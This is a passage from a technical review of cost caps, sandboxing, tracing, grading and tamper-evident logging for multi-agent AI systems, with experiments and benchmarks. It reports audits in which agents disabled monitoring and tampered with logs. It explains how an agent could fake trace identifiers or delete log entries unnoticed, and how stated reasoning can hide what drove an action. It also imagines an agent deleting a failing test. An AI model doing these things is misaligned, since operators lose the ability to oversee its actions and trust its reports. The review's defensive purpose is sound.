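| 256-kilobyte message and reply | Two programs in one virtual machine | 374.5 microseconds instead of 171.8 |
| Socket throughput (data sent per second) | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| Most reading and writing of files | Direct access to the disk | At most 14% overhead |
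| Small writes, each saved to disk at once | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower throughput |
| Average agent task | OpenShell in one virtual machine | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 |

The signal is faster than in another way of connecting two virtual machines, because the firmware delivers it directly instead of going through the host. This doesn't mean that an agent runs faster under Airlock than without it. The drop in throughput mostly affects agents that move large amounts of data.

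Abdollahi and colleagues ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on 12 whole tasks, six times in each configuration. Under Airlock, the work done on the machine took 33% longer, but the total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent over 70% of it waiting for the model. Keeping a tamper-proof log added another 4%. The 7% is approximate because the number of steps varied between runs. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner under Airlock, with fewer steps on average. The team didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

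No commercial processor offered the Arm security features that Airlock needs, so the team measured its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates them in software. The configuration had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, where network and disk signals should pass through the host less often. The board can be used to estimate these delays, but it lacks the hardware that would stop a malicious host from accessing the virtual machines' memory. The case for Airlock's security therefore rests on an analysis of its design. The experiments did not test it against an agent trying to escape.

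## Experiments on spending limits

An agent that stays inside its sandbox and uses only permitted tools can still spend too much. It is simple to test whether a spending limit holds, since a run either stays under its cap or goes over. It is harder to measure how much useful work the limit prevents, or to determine which agents should get the money.

### Three children and one balance

Khan tested three child agents sharing a budget of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Each child tries to make one model call, with an estimated cost of 31 units and an actual cost of 23. In the unprotected version, each child checks the balance before its call and records the cost afterwards. While the first child waits for a reply, the program runs the other two, whose checks still show 60 units, so all three calls go ahead and cost 69 units in total.

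The unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs. Three other designs never did: a shared counter with a lock, a locked balance written in Rust, and a budget that the parent splits into separate shares before the children start.

| Design | Budget | Children that made a call | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
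| Locked balance in Rust, with a shorter prompt | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the lock, one child reserves 31 units, leaving 29, and the program refuses the other two children. When the call ends, 8 unused units return and the balance rises to 37, so another child could run if the parent tried again.

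When the budget of 60 units was split among the children, they stayed within it only because none had enough units to make its call. The test with 100 units is more informative because each child had 33 units, enough for the 31 it had to reserve, and all of them finished their work within the budget.

Khan ran the model at its most predictable setting, so the 30 runs are nearly identical. They show how the error arises, but not how often it happens on real platforms. When Khan varied the budget, the unprotected version overspent only when the budget was below 69 units, the total cost of the calls, so a developer who tests with a generous budget would miss the error.

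The race can occur only with two or more agents. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, as did Khan's Rust library of more than a thousand lines. Both used the same cost estimates. Khan also tested the library in 160 runs that varied how randomly the model chose its words, and these are better evidence that its cap holds. None overspent, and the library never refused a call that would have fit within the budget.

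### Limits that count steps or check too late

Khan also tested five common tools with a two-cent cap and an agent that kept retrying a failed step. All five let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs. Three of them, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns, regardless of what each one cost. With a cap of about half a cent, such limits let an agent overshoot by as much as 1,395% of the cap.

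The other two, a cost monitor added to LangGraph and a LiteLLM gateway, did count money. In the configurations Khan tested, both checked the total after each call, so one call too many always went through. One extra call is a large share of a two-cent budget but a tiny share of a $10 budget, unless many agents make their extra call at the same moment.

### The price of a safe estimate

Khan's cap holds only if the cost estimate is never too low. The default method for Anthropic's models estimates the input from the length of the request in bytes and doubles the result. The doubling is necessary because the true count was up to 1.88 times the undoubled estimate for requests with deeply nested tool definitions, which leaves a margin of only about 6%.

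| Method | Reservation compared with actual cost | Delay added to each call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes, with a fixed margin | Usually given as 4–6 times; average 6.2, median 2.5 | None |
| Length in bytes, with a margin that adapts | Median 2.1 times | None |
| Counting tokens exactly first | 1.0–1.1 times | 0.9–1.7 seconds |

The gap between the average and the median for the default method means that some calls reserve far more than they need, which can stop work that the budget could pay for. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and gave an agent 40 small tasks and five cents. It finished 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library refused the other 18 although 0.96 cents remained. The average task had cost 0.18 cents, but the program was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents, which was more than the remaining budget. The leftover money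 would have covered about five more tasks. Counting tokens exactly would probably have let those tasks run, but would have added a second or so to each call.

The cap also depends on the provider reporting usage accurately. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 67% of sessions went over the cap, with an average overrun of 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Checking the actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. An error of a factor of five is extreme, but Khan cites four problem reports from one agent framework in which usage figures were missing or wrong.

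### What caps do to the work

Stopping an agent early may save money or end a job that was about to succeed. Ye and Tan tried to measure both effects on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and a second tested it and asked for corrections, repeating the process until the second agent approved the code or the pair reached a limit. The pair attempted each problem once under a contract and once without one.

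| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Most rounds allowed | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds used | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90%, but the token limit can't have caused this. The variance that Ye and Tan report for the contracted runs corresponds to a standard deviation *s* of about 3,200 tokens. Among *n* values, none can lie further from the average than

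*s* × (*n* − 1) / √*n*

which for 70 problems is about 26,000. No contracted run can therefore have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so the limit of 50,000 never stopped one.

The saving must have come from the other changes. The contract halved the number of rounds, allowed at most six model calls, and came with prompts that told the agents how much of their budget was left. Tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to 770, so fewer calls explain only part of the saving. The agents may have written less because they knew the budget. The tighter limits may also have cut off a few runaway loops, since usage without a contract varied enormously. The experiment can't separate these causes.

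The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with the contract and 42 without it. If the contract had no effect on success, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in eight, so the loss may not be real, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The contract was still worthwhile for an operator who can tolerate some failures, because the agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with it, compared with 58,000 without it.

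In a second experiment, Ye and Tan had a coordinating agent divide 100,000 tokens among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer. They ran it on 50 topics, and the shares never added up to more than the total. The agent described earlier, which had a share of 40,000 tokens and used 56,000, was one of these. If the other two agents had used all of their combined 60,000 tokens, the job would have used 116,000, even though the shares fitted within the total.

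The contracts also made the quality of the reports 26.7 times less variable, but most of that difference comes from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, quality was 1.4 times less variable. The main benefit of a cap may be preventing an occasional disaster, though a single case can't establish how often a cap would prevent one.

Time limits can do more harm than token limits. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different settings. It solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. It ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles in the shorter setting and 10% in the longer one. If every timeout counted as a failure, the model gave wrong answers to 4% of the puzzles in both settings, so timeouts explain nearly all of the difference in success rate.

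How much a strict spending limit reduces accuracy also depends on the task. *OrgAgent* (2026) compares strict, balanced and uncapped policies in a system of agents organised like a company. The strict policy always used the fewest tokens. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents, the looser policies generally gave better answers. On SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are each about a single passage, the policy made little difference to accuracy.

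Current models also show diminishing returns on professional work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, raising the budget of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from $1 to $5 improved its score by 30.4 percentage points. Going from $5 to $10 added another 6.3, and going from $10 to $50 added 6.7. The gain per dollar fell from 7.6 points at the bottom of the range to 0.17 at the top. A $10 cap would have lowered this agent's score only slightly, but a $1 cap would have severely limited its performance. An operator can find where returns drop off only by running typical jobs at several budgets.

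### Who should get the money

Ye and Tan describe equal, proportional and negotiated shares but don't compare the results. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) ran such a comparison on 150 programming tasks. Their agents worked in four phases: planning, breaking down the task, writing the code and refining it. Each task had a fixed budget, such as half its cost without a limit, and only the division among the phases changed.

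ZEBRA asks a language model how many tokens each phase would need to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential quality. From the answers it fits a curve for each phase,

*f*(*x*) = *a* × (1 − e^(−*bx*))

where *x* is the money spent, *a* is the most the phase can contribute and *b* is how quickly it gets there. A solver then moves money between phases until the last cent does equally much good in each.

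Suppose $1 covers planning and refining. Planning can contribute at most 0.3, with *b* = 10, and refining at most 0.6, with *b* = 2. An equal split gives a total of 0.68, because planning is almost at its ceiling by 50 cents and much of that money adds little. The solver gives planning 24 cents and refining 76, for a total of 0.74. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tested a version that multiplies the phases' contributions, so that one weak phase lowers the whole result. This version did best when the budget was small.

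| How the agents divided half the usual budget | Score, compared with no limit |
|---|---|
| ZEBRA, multiplying version | 94.4% |
| In proportion to past spending on each phase | About 93% |
| A language model chose the shares | 88.1% |
| Equal shares | About 85% |

The model that chose the shares directly gave refinement about half the budget on both easy and hard tasks, and 30% of the budget went to phases that couldn't use it. ZEBRA gave refinement a larger share on hard tasks and left 20% of the budget unused. The two methods performed about equally well on easy tasks.

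Dividing a budget according to past spending worked nearly as well as ZEBRA, and it needs no extra model call. A platform's own records are probably the best starting point if it runs the same kind of job repeatedly. Equal shares can also be enough when the phases of a job matter about equally, as in a three-phase question-answering job where equal shares matched ZEBRA and both did better than the model's own choice.

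The comparison leaves out the cost of ZEBRA's planning call, which took about a third of the budget when the budget was half its usual size. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen counted the call against the budget, ZEBRA still did better at 80% of the usual budget, but at half, its advantage on the question-answering job was no longer statistically significant. The programming tasks cost only a cent or two each, though, and one planning call would hardly matter in a $10 job.

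ZEBRA fixes the budget shares before work starts, and a version that redistributed money partway through did no better. This is a slight reason to doubt that Ye and Tan's pool of unused money would help.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, decide at every step where to spend next. Their system is a single agent that explores several lines of reasoning as branches of a search tree, which is different from a tree of agents. The model scores each branch by how much progress it has made, *V*, and the software picks the next branch at random with a weight of

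*V*^(1/*r*)

where *r* is the fraction of the budget left. Take two branches with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With a full budget, the better one gets the next step 67% of the time. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4 and the figure rises to 94%. The agent explores while it can afford to and then concentrates on its best lead.

Li and colleagues compared this with running independent attempts and taking a majority vote. On four sets of questions that each require several searches, an open model called GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% correctly with five tool calls. The voting method managed 19.4% with the same budget and 33.4% with 20 calls. The team then removed parts of the system, using a budget of ten calls:

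| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a vote | 26.8% |
| Search tree, next branch chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Search tree with progress scores | 30.9% |
| Search tree with progress scores and the budget rule | 38.8% |

Branching without guidance did worse than not branching. The budget rule added almost eight points, more than the scored tree had gained over voting. The software applied this rule, so the model didn't have to decide how to respond to a shrinking budget.

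### Telling a model what it has left

Many harnesses include the remaining budget in the prompt in the hope that the model will adjust. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found that this does little for small models without special training. They gave two open Qwen3.5 models tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. The larger model finished 37% of the tasks within a 36-step limit, and the smaller one finished 19%. When the limit was on tokens, the larger model stayed within it less than half the time.

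Ordinary training for task success didn't fix this. The model improved at the tasks but used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated. It changed its behaviour only when the training reward depended on the budget. The team compared eleven training rewards, including these:

| Reward for a run that exceeds the budget | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|
| A penalty for overspending that grows with how often and how far it happens | 2.92 points |
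| Zero, even if the task succeeds | 3.33 points |
| Minus one | 6.00 points |
| The run stops at the limit | 7.56 points |

The gap measures how many tasks each model finished within budget. Giving no credit for over-budget successes worked almost as well as the most elaborate rule. A reward of minus one generally produced the best compliance but fewer completed tasks, perhaps because the models became hesitant near the limit. Stopping training runs at the limit removed the part where the model could have learned the consequences of overspending.

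The trained models also made more requests per step when they had fewer steps available, about 1.9 with ten steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The learned behaviour carried over to budgets not used in training and to a different set of assistant tasks. None of the models stayed within every budget, so a platform would still need a hard cap. The two models had 4 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have.

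Large models can also make the opposite mistake and use too little of their budget. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a controlling agent assigned work to other agents, and all of them drew on one allowance of model calls. The software reported how many calls were left. On a benchmark that requires rebuilding whole programs, a controller using GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. Its score stayed near 64% as the allowance grew from 400 calls to 1,200. More work would have helped here, though stopping early can be sensible. A second controller followed a fixed routine of assessing progress, proposing next steps, weighing them against the remaining budget and then assigning the work. It used most of the allowance, and its score rose from 64.1% to 71.5%.

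The routine itself uses calls, which matters when few are available. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the elaborate controller scored 56.6% and the simple one 62.7%. At 1,200 calls, the elaborate one scored higher, 67.2% to 65.3%. The software checked the cap only between rounds of work, so agents already running could finish, and usage reached as much as 101% of the cap.

The two studies suggest that a stated budget changes little unless training or the harness attaches some consequence to it. Neither study included a matching group of agents without budget information, so neither isolates the effect of the budget message. Lamb and colleagues cite earlier work in which such messages helped large models when combined with methods for planning and checking the work.

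### More agents on the same budget

Starting another agent spends part of the budget before any work begins. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for what remains. If *K* agents take part in *T* rounds under a total limit of *B* tokens, and *C* is what each agent uses for its instructions and for repeating earlier messages, the amount left for reasoning in each call is

(*B* − *K* × *C*) / (*K* × *T*)

Suppose the limit is 20,000 tokens and *C* is 1,000. A single agent answering in one call has 19,000 tokens for reasoning. Four agents that talk for three rounds each have 1,333 tokens per call, and fewer if repeated messages make *C* grow.

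In a test on questions that combine several facts, this disadvantage outweighed any benefit of teamwork. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with several working in sequence, given the same requested thinking budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 55.1% of questions correctly and the group 50.7%. With only 100 tokens, the group led by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote almost four times as much visible text, so it hardly kept to the same budget. The questions were short and fit easily in one context, so the result applies less to a job like the web shop's, where three agents can edit three files at once.

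In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 started child agents in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13%. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results. A spending cap that suits one model may therefore be too low for its replacement, even if the prices are the same.

There is almost no evidence on deeper trees. Khan, Ye and Tan, and Dahal and colleagues mainly tested a single layer of agents below a parent or controller. ZEBRA's phases run in a fixed order, and the other two studies of budget use each had one agent. Dahal and colleagues included a system whose agents can start copies of themselves, but only as a comparison, and they don't break down its spending by level. Talluri and colleagues' proof covers trees of any depth, and they timed their budget check at 0.65 microseconds, but they didn't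 run it on a live tree.

Khan's unusable 60-unit split could become a common problem when agents are nested deeply. If a $10 budget is split equally at each level and every agent starts five children, each agent two levels below the root has at most 40 cents, and each agent on the third level has at most 8. A call that needs a 21-cent reservation can run on the second level but not on the third. Total spending would stay within the cap, but the parents would have spent money planning work that none of their children could afford.

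## Recording and evaluating what a tree of agents did

When a tree of agents uses up its $10 budget, the bill shows that the money was spent but not which agent spent it or who started that agent. To find out, the operator needs a record that links each model call and tool call to an agent, and each agent to its parent.

### How a trace links agents

Every span in a trace has its own identifier, a parent identifier that points to the span that caused it, and a trace identifier shared by all spans in the run. Software can use these to rebuild the tree after the run. Many platforms use the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records.

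Inside one program, the tracing library keeps track of the identifiers by itself. A child agent may run in a separate process or on another machine, so the harness has to hand them on at every spawn:

1. The parent's harness opens a span for the tool call that starts the child.
2. It puts the trace identifier and that span's identifier into a short string called traceparent. A web request carries the string in a header. For a new process on the same machine, OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes how the parent copies its environment variables, changes the copy and gives it to the child.
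3. The child's harness reads the string when it starts. It gives its own spans the same trace identifier and makes the tool call their parent.
4. If the child starts a grandchild, its harness does the same with its own tool call.

Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a child agent's model calls and tool calls appear under the parent's tool call, so the whole chain forms one trace. The feature is in beta. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* explains that the Copilot SDK can include trace identifiers in its messages to the command-line agent, so that the agent's work appears under the request that triggered it.

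### Adding up the cost of a tree

Suppose the root agent in the web shop job starts two children, one for the orders file and one for the products file, and the orders child starts a reviewer. At the illustrative prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, without caching, the trace might contain these amounts:

| Agent | Started by | Input tokens | Output tokens | Own cost | Cost with descendants |
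|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Developer | 100,000 | 4,000 | $0.36 | $2.07 |
| Orders | Root | 200,000 | 10,000 | $0.75 | $1.29 |
| Reviewer | Orders | 150,000 | 6,000 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| Products | Root | 120,000 | 4,000 | $0.42 | $0.42 |

Software fills in the last column from the bottom of the tree upward:

total(agent) = own cost + sum of total(child) over its children

The orders branch accounts for 62% of the cost, including 54 cents for a reviewer that the root agent never requested.

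Suppose the orders child never receives the traceparent string. According to Elastic, which sells monitoring software, later spans then start a new trace, and the links between parents and children disappear. The root's trace shows 78 cents, and a second trace shows $1.29 with nothing to connect it to the job. The reviewer is also recorded in the wrong trace, although its own harness worked correctly. The company's total is still $2.07, so the bill won't reveal the fault, but a cap that adds up spending by trace identifier would miss the $1.29.

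Incidents also become harder to investigate. If the reviewer read a poisoned web page and the root later emailed the customer list to a stranger, the two events would sit in unrelated records. Claude Code also puts a session identifier on its spans by default, which an operator can use to gather those records. The identifier shows that the agents belonged to one session but not which agent started which.

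Totals can also be too high. In OpenTelemetry's format, token counts appear on the span for a whole agent as well as on the spans for its model calls. A program that adds up every span could count the same tokens twice and report $4.14 for this job. Adding up only the model calls is safer.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify the fields a span should have and their names. They have changed quickly. The database company Greptime (2026) lists additions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including fields for tool calls in 1.38, MCP in 1.39, cached tokens in 1.40 and reasoning tokens in 1.41. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found that everything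 there was still marked "Development" on 4 December, which means that names can change.

The count of tokens written to a cache apparently has a new name. The older official text calls it "cache_creation", and Holloran's description calls it "cache_write". A dashboard that looks for the old name would show no cache writes.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for an agent's name, identifier, version, conversation, model and token counts. Tool calls have their own kind of span, and since version 1.41 the span's name has to include the tool's name. The span omits the tool's arguments unless the operator turns them on. The version from before the conventions moved has no field for the parent agent, depth in the tree, permission scope or remaining budget. The parent can be identified only through the links between spans, so a platform needs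 to add its own field to support searches such as "every agent at depth 3".

There is no field for dollars either, so monitoring software works out the cost from the provider, the model and the token counts. The company Harness warns in its *GenAI Span Attribute Reference* that a span without these fields can't be priced. Holloran recommends keeping the price list outside the spans, so that nobody has to rewrite old records when a price changes.

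Providers also count input differently. OpenAI's figure includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's leaves them out and reports them separately. Take a call with 30,000 input tokens, of which 27,000 came from the cache, and suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. The input costs

3,000 × $3/million + 27,000 × $0.30/million = 1.71 cents

A program that multiplies each provider's input figure by the full price would report 9 cents for OpenAI and 0.9 cents for Anthropic. Under the conventions, the input figure should include cached tokens, which are also listed separately, so the software that creates the span has to convert Anthropic's figures first.

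Support for the conventions is spreading but uneven. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October that sends traces from its API, managed agents and SDKs to customers' monitoring tools. Adapting each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), and the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work. A gateway can produce spans without changes to the agents, but Wang points out that it misses local tools, planning and any call that bypasses it.

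### How much to keep

By default, the conventions leave out prompts, replies and tool arguments. Holloran gives three reasons: this content contains users' personal data, it can exceed the size limits of monitoring systems, and a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's database. The default trace can therefore show that the reviewer made nine calls and cost 54 cents, but not that a web page contained an instruction to ask for the customer list.

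An operator who turns on content recording should store each new message once, outside the trace, and put a reference to it in the span. A span that holds a call's full input repeats the whole history from the spans before it. The 30-step agent described earlier ends with a history of 60,000 tokens, but its spans would hold 930,000. At about four bytes per token, that is 3.7 MB instead of 0.24 MB, and a tree of 13 such agents would take up 48 MB instead of 3 MB. Storing the messages separately also lets the operator delete the text after a month and keep the token counts for years.

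Many platforms save space by keeping only a sample of traces. If they keep one in ten at random, there is a 90% chance that they discard the trace of a single harmful run. Sampling is fine for measuring typical delays, but an operator should add up costs before sampling and keep the trace of every run that has permission to do something irreversible.

### Grading the result and grading the path

A trace records what the agents did, but someone still has to judge how well they did it. The simplest way is to grade the final result, for example by running the web shop's tests on the finished code. This gives equal credit to every route to a good result, including ones the grader's author never thought of. But it can miss bad behavior along the way. If the orders child deletes a test it can't get to pass, the remaining tests all pass. The tests can also pass when an agent has leaked a supplier's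 contract.

Grading the trajectory can catch both problems, but it can also penalize good work. For example, a rule that the child must read the authentication file before editing would fail a child that found the same pattern elsewhere. Trajectory rules work best when they forbid actions that are never acceptable or require steps that every acceptable run must include, such as running the tests after the last edit.

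Either the result or the trajectory can go to ordinary code or to a model that acts as grader:

| | Suitable for a rule in code | Suitable for a model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Do all the tests that existed before the job still exist and pass? | Would a customer understand the new error messages? |
| Trajectory | Did any agent write outside its own directory? | Did the parent's summary keep the child's warnings? |

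Checks written in code give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run, but they cover only what someone has defined. A model can judge meaning, though its verdicts may vary. It also reads the same untrusted text as the agents did, so a planted instruction that fooled a child agent could also fool the model grading it.

Reading a trajectory costs less than producing it. Input for the 30-step agent above cost $2.79 before caching, while a grader could read its 60,000-token history once for 18 cents. The histories of 13 such agents total 780,000 tokens, which may not fit in one context, so the grader might have to read them separately and miss problems that span several agents.

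False alarms can be the larger burden. Suppose 1% of runs contain a harmful action, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. Of every 1,000 runs, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real, and a person has to read about 59 trajectories to find 9 problems.

OpenTelemetry has a standard event for attaching a grader's score, label and explanation to the operation being graded. As Wang stresses, the event only stores the result, and another program has to do the grading.

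### Which agent and which step caused a failure

Suppose the reviewer reports that the orders tests pass when they don't. The orders child repeats this, the root merges the code, and the shop stops taking orders. Researchers call the task of finding the responsible agent and step failure attribution. The usual target is the decisive error, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure:

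*t*(err) = min {*t* : the action at step *t* is incorrect and contributed to the failure}

By this rule the reviewer is at fault, unless the orders child gave it the wrong test command. In that case the decisive error came earlier, in the task text that the reviewer followed.

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. It has 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 come from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. In the original tests, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 longer traces in which people marked every error. A model has to find each error and name its type. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro,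 scored 11%.

Methods have improved since, but finding the step remains hard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), from October, reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When. Across all those methods, step accuracy was still markedly lower than agent accuracy. When a language model simply screened the logs, it got these results:

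| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand (58) | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| Assembled automatically (126) | 42.1% | 29.4% |

The 19.0% is 11 logs out of 58. With so few logs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 31%, so a lead of a few points on this benchmark means little.

Scores also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports one measure that accepts any prediction within *δ* steps of the labelled step. On a 50-step log, a random guess has a 2% chance of matching the labelled step exactly, but a 22% chance of falling within five steps of it if it is near the middle. For one of its systems, *BLADE* (2026) accepts any turn by the right agent in the right round, because the labels there are no more precise. It also withholds the correct answer to the task from every method, which is the fairer test for an operator,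 who rarely has that answer when a real job fails.

### How reliable the labels are

Human experts labelled Who&When over several rounds until they agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that other answers were wrong. In the web shop failure, one expert could blame the reviewer for its false report and another the root for merging without running the tests itself, since either agent could have prevented the damage. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that scores are low mainly because benchmarks allow one cause per failure, although many failures have several. The paper reports much better results from a benchmark that accepts several causes. Some of the gain is to be expected, because a longer list of accepted answers is easier to match. Even so, the paper sensibly advises operators to ask several models, several times, and collect the different explanations.

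According to *ReCast* (2026), a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, gets its labels by inserting an error at a known step of a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failed trajectories from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error. The position of each inserted error is certain, but it is a little less certain that the error caused the failure, because agents sometimes fail by chance and the run might have failed from that point anyway. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* had to remove data left over from the benchmark's construction that revealed where the errors were.

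These tools are best used to choose which part of a long trace to read first. A tool that names the wrong agent about half the time is too unreliable to be the sole basis for revoking a child's permissions. The three systems that *BLADE* takes from Who&When Pro are a lead agent with specialists, a group that debates and a fixed pipeline, so they provide little evidence about trees four or five levels deep.

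### Reading what the model says about its reasons

Some traces include the model's explanation of its reasoning. This can help an investigator find where a plan changed, but it comes from the model being investigated and may leave out what influenced the action. In a 2025 experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that an innocent explanation is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the action.

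Providers may also withhold the reasoning or return only a summary, and Wang notes that agent spans don't expose the reasoning. An investigation should therefore start from the child's actions, including which file it opened, which address it contacted and what it sent, and should rely on those actions if the stated reasons conflict with them.

### Whether anyone has changed the record

An attacker who controls an agent has good reason to edit the log. A hash chain makes some edits detectable. Each entry stores a hash of its own contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

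*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*ᵢ is the record and H is a standard hash function. Suppose a log has five entries, and in the fourth an agent reads a supplier's contract. If someone changes "contract" to "price list" there, the entry no longer matches *h*₄. If they recalculate *h*₄, it no longer matches the value that went into *h*₅. Removing the entry breaks the chain in the same way.

But if the attacker deletes entries four and five, the first three still form a perfect chain, and nothing in them indicates that more entries followed. Muruaga, whose permission system keeps such a log, points out this weakness and suggests either regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach or using a store that only accepts additions. With an outside copy of *h*₅, an auditor would notice that the log ends too early. The copy also exposes an attacker who changes an early entry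 and then recalculates every later hash. If the system publishes a hash once a minute, though, the attacker can still delete up to a minute of the most recent entries undetected.

Muruaga's system also refuses any action it can't log. Before each action, it checks that it can reach the log store and then writes an entry. Every action that passes through the checkpoint therefore has an entry. A crash may come between the entry and the action, so the entry proves that the system allowed the action but not that it happened. A second entry recording the outcome would settle most such cases.

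Under this rule, a fault in the log store stops every agent in the tree. A store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. An operator could apply the rule only to irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing messages, so that agents can keep reading files during an outage.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

None of this helps if the agent controls the program that writes the log entries. Ordinary tracing often runs inside the sandbox, where environment variables turn it on and supply the trace identifier. An agent with a shell could start a program with tracing off, or with another job's identifier so that its costs appear under that job. The traceparent string has no signature to prevent this. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found agents disabling their monitoring and tampering with logs.

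The Airlock system writes its log in a virtual machine that the agent can't enter. It records the policies in force, each decision about a file, each connection the agent asks for and each connection that actually leaves the machine. It copies the entries in short batches to an outside ledger that accepts only additions. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger, but file access doesn't, so an attacker who went on to take over the logging machine could erase at most the last few seconds of file-access records.

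Airlock logs every file that the agent creates, renames or deletes, but to save time and storage it combines all the reads and writes of one open file into a single entry. An investigator can tell that the agent opened the contract, but not which paragraph it read or why. Because all the child agents share one machine, the log also can't reliably show which child took an action. The harness's trace has that information, so an operator needs both records and a way to match them, such as by time and destination. If the two disagree, Airlock's external log is the better evidence of what left the machine.

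A log that nobody can alter also makes it hard to remove personal data. If an entry contains a customer's name and the customer asks the shop to erase it, deleting the entry breaks the chain, and an outside ledger may not allow deletion. The shop can avoid this by keeping the text in ordinary storage and putting only its hash in the log. It calculates the hash with a secret random value so that nobody can recover a name by guessing. It can then delete the text and the random value without breaking the chain.

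## Incident reports on overspending and failed containment

Companies can use traces and logs to investigate their own failures. Outsiders learn about those failures from bug reports, blog posts and the statements companies choose to publish, some of which are far easier to check than others.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Besides the library and experiments described earlier, Khan compiled a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 open-source agent projects, dating from 2023 to 2026. The search had three steps:

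1. Choose projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a cost or token limit or had a bug report about overspending.
2. Search their bug reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".
3. Keep a report if it gave a loss or a token count, described a specific cause, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

This produced 110 entries, each with a link and a quotation. Besides the 63 overruns, the entries include 28 gaps that a project's maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a limit that didn't exist, and 5 borderline cases. Khan dates the two main searches to summer and autumn 2025 and added only four entries later, but 15 entries come from 2026, so some of those dates must be wrong. Readers can still check each case through its link.

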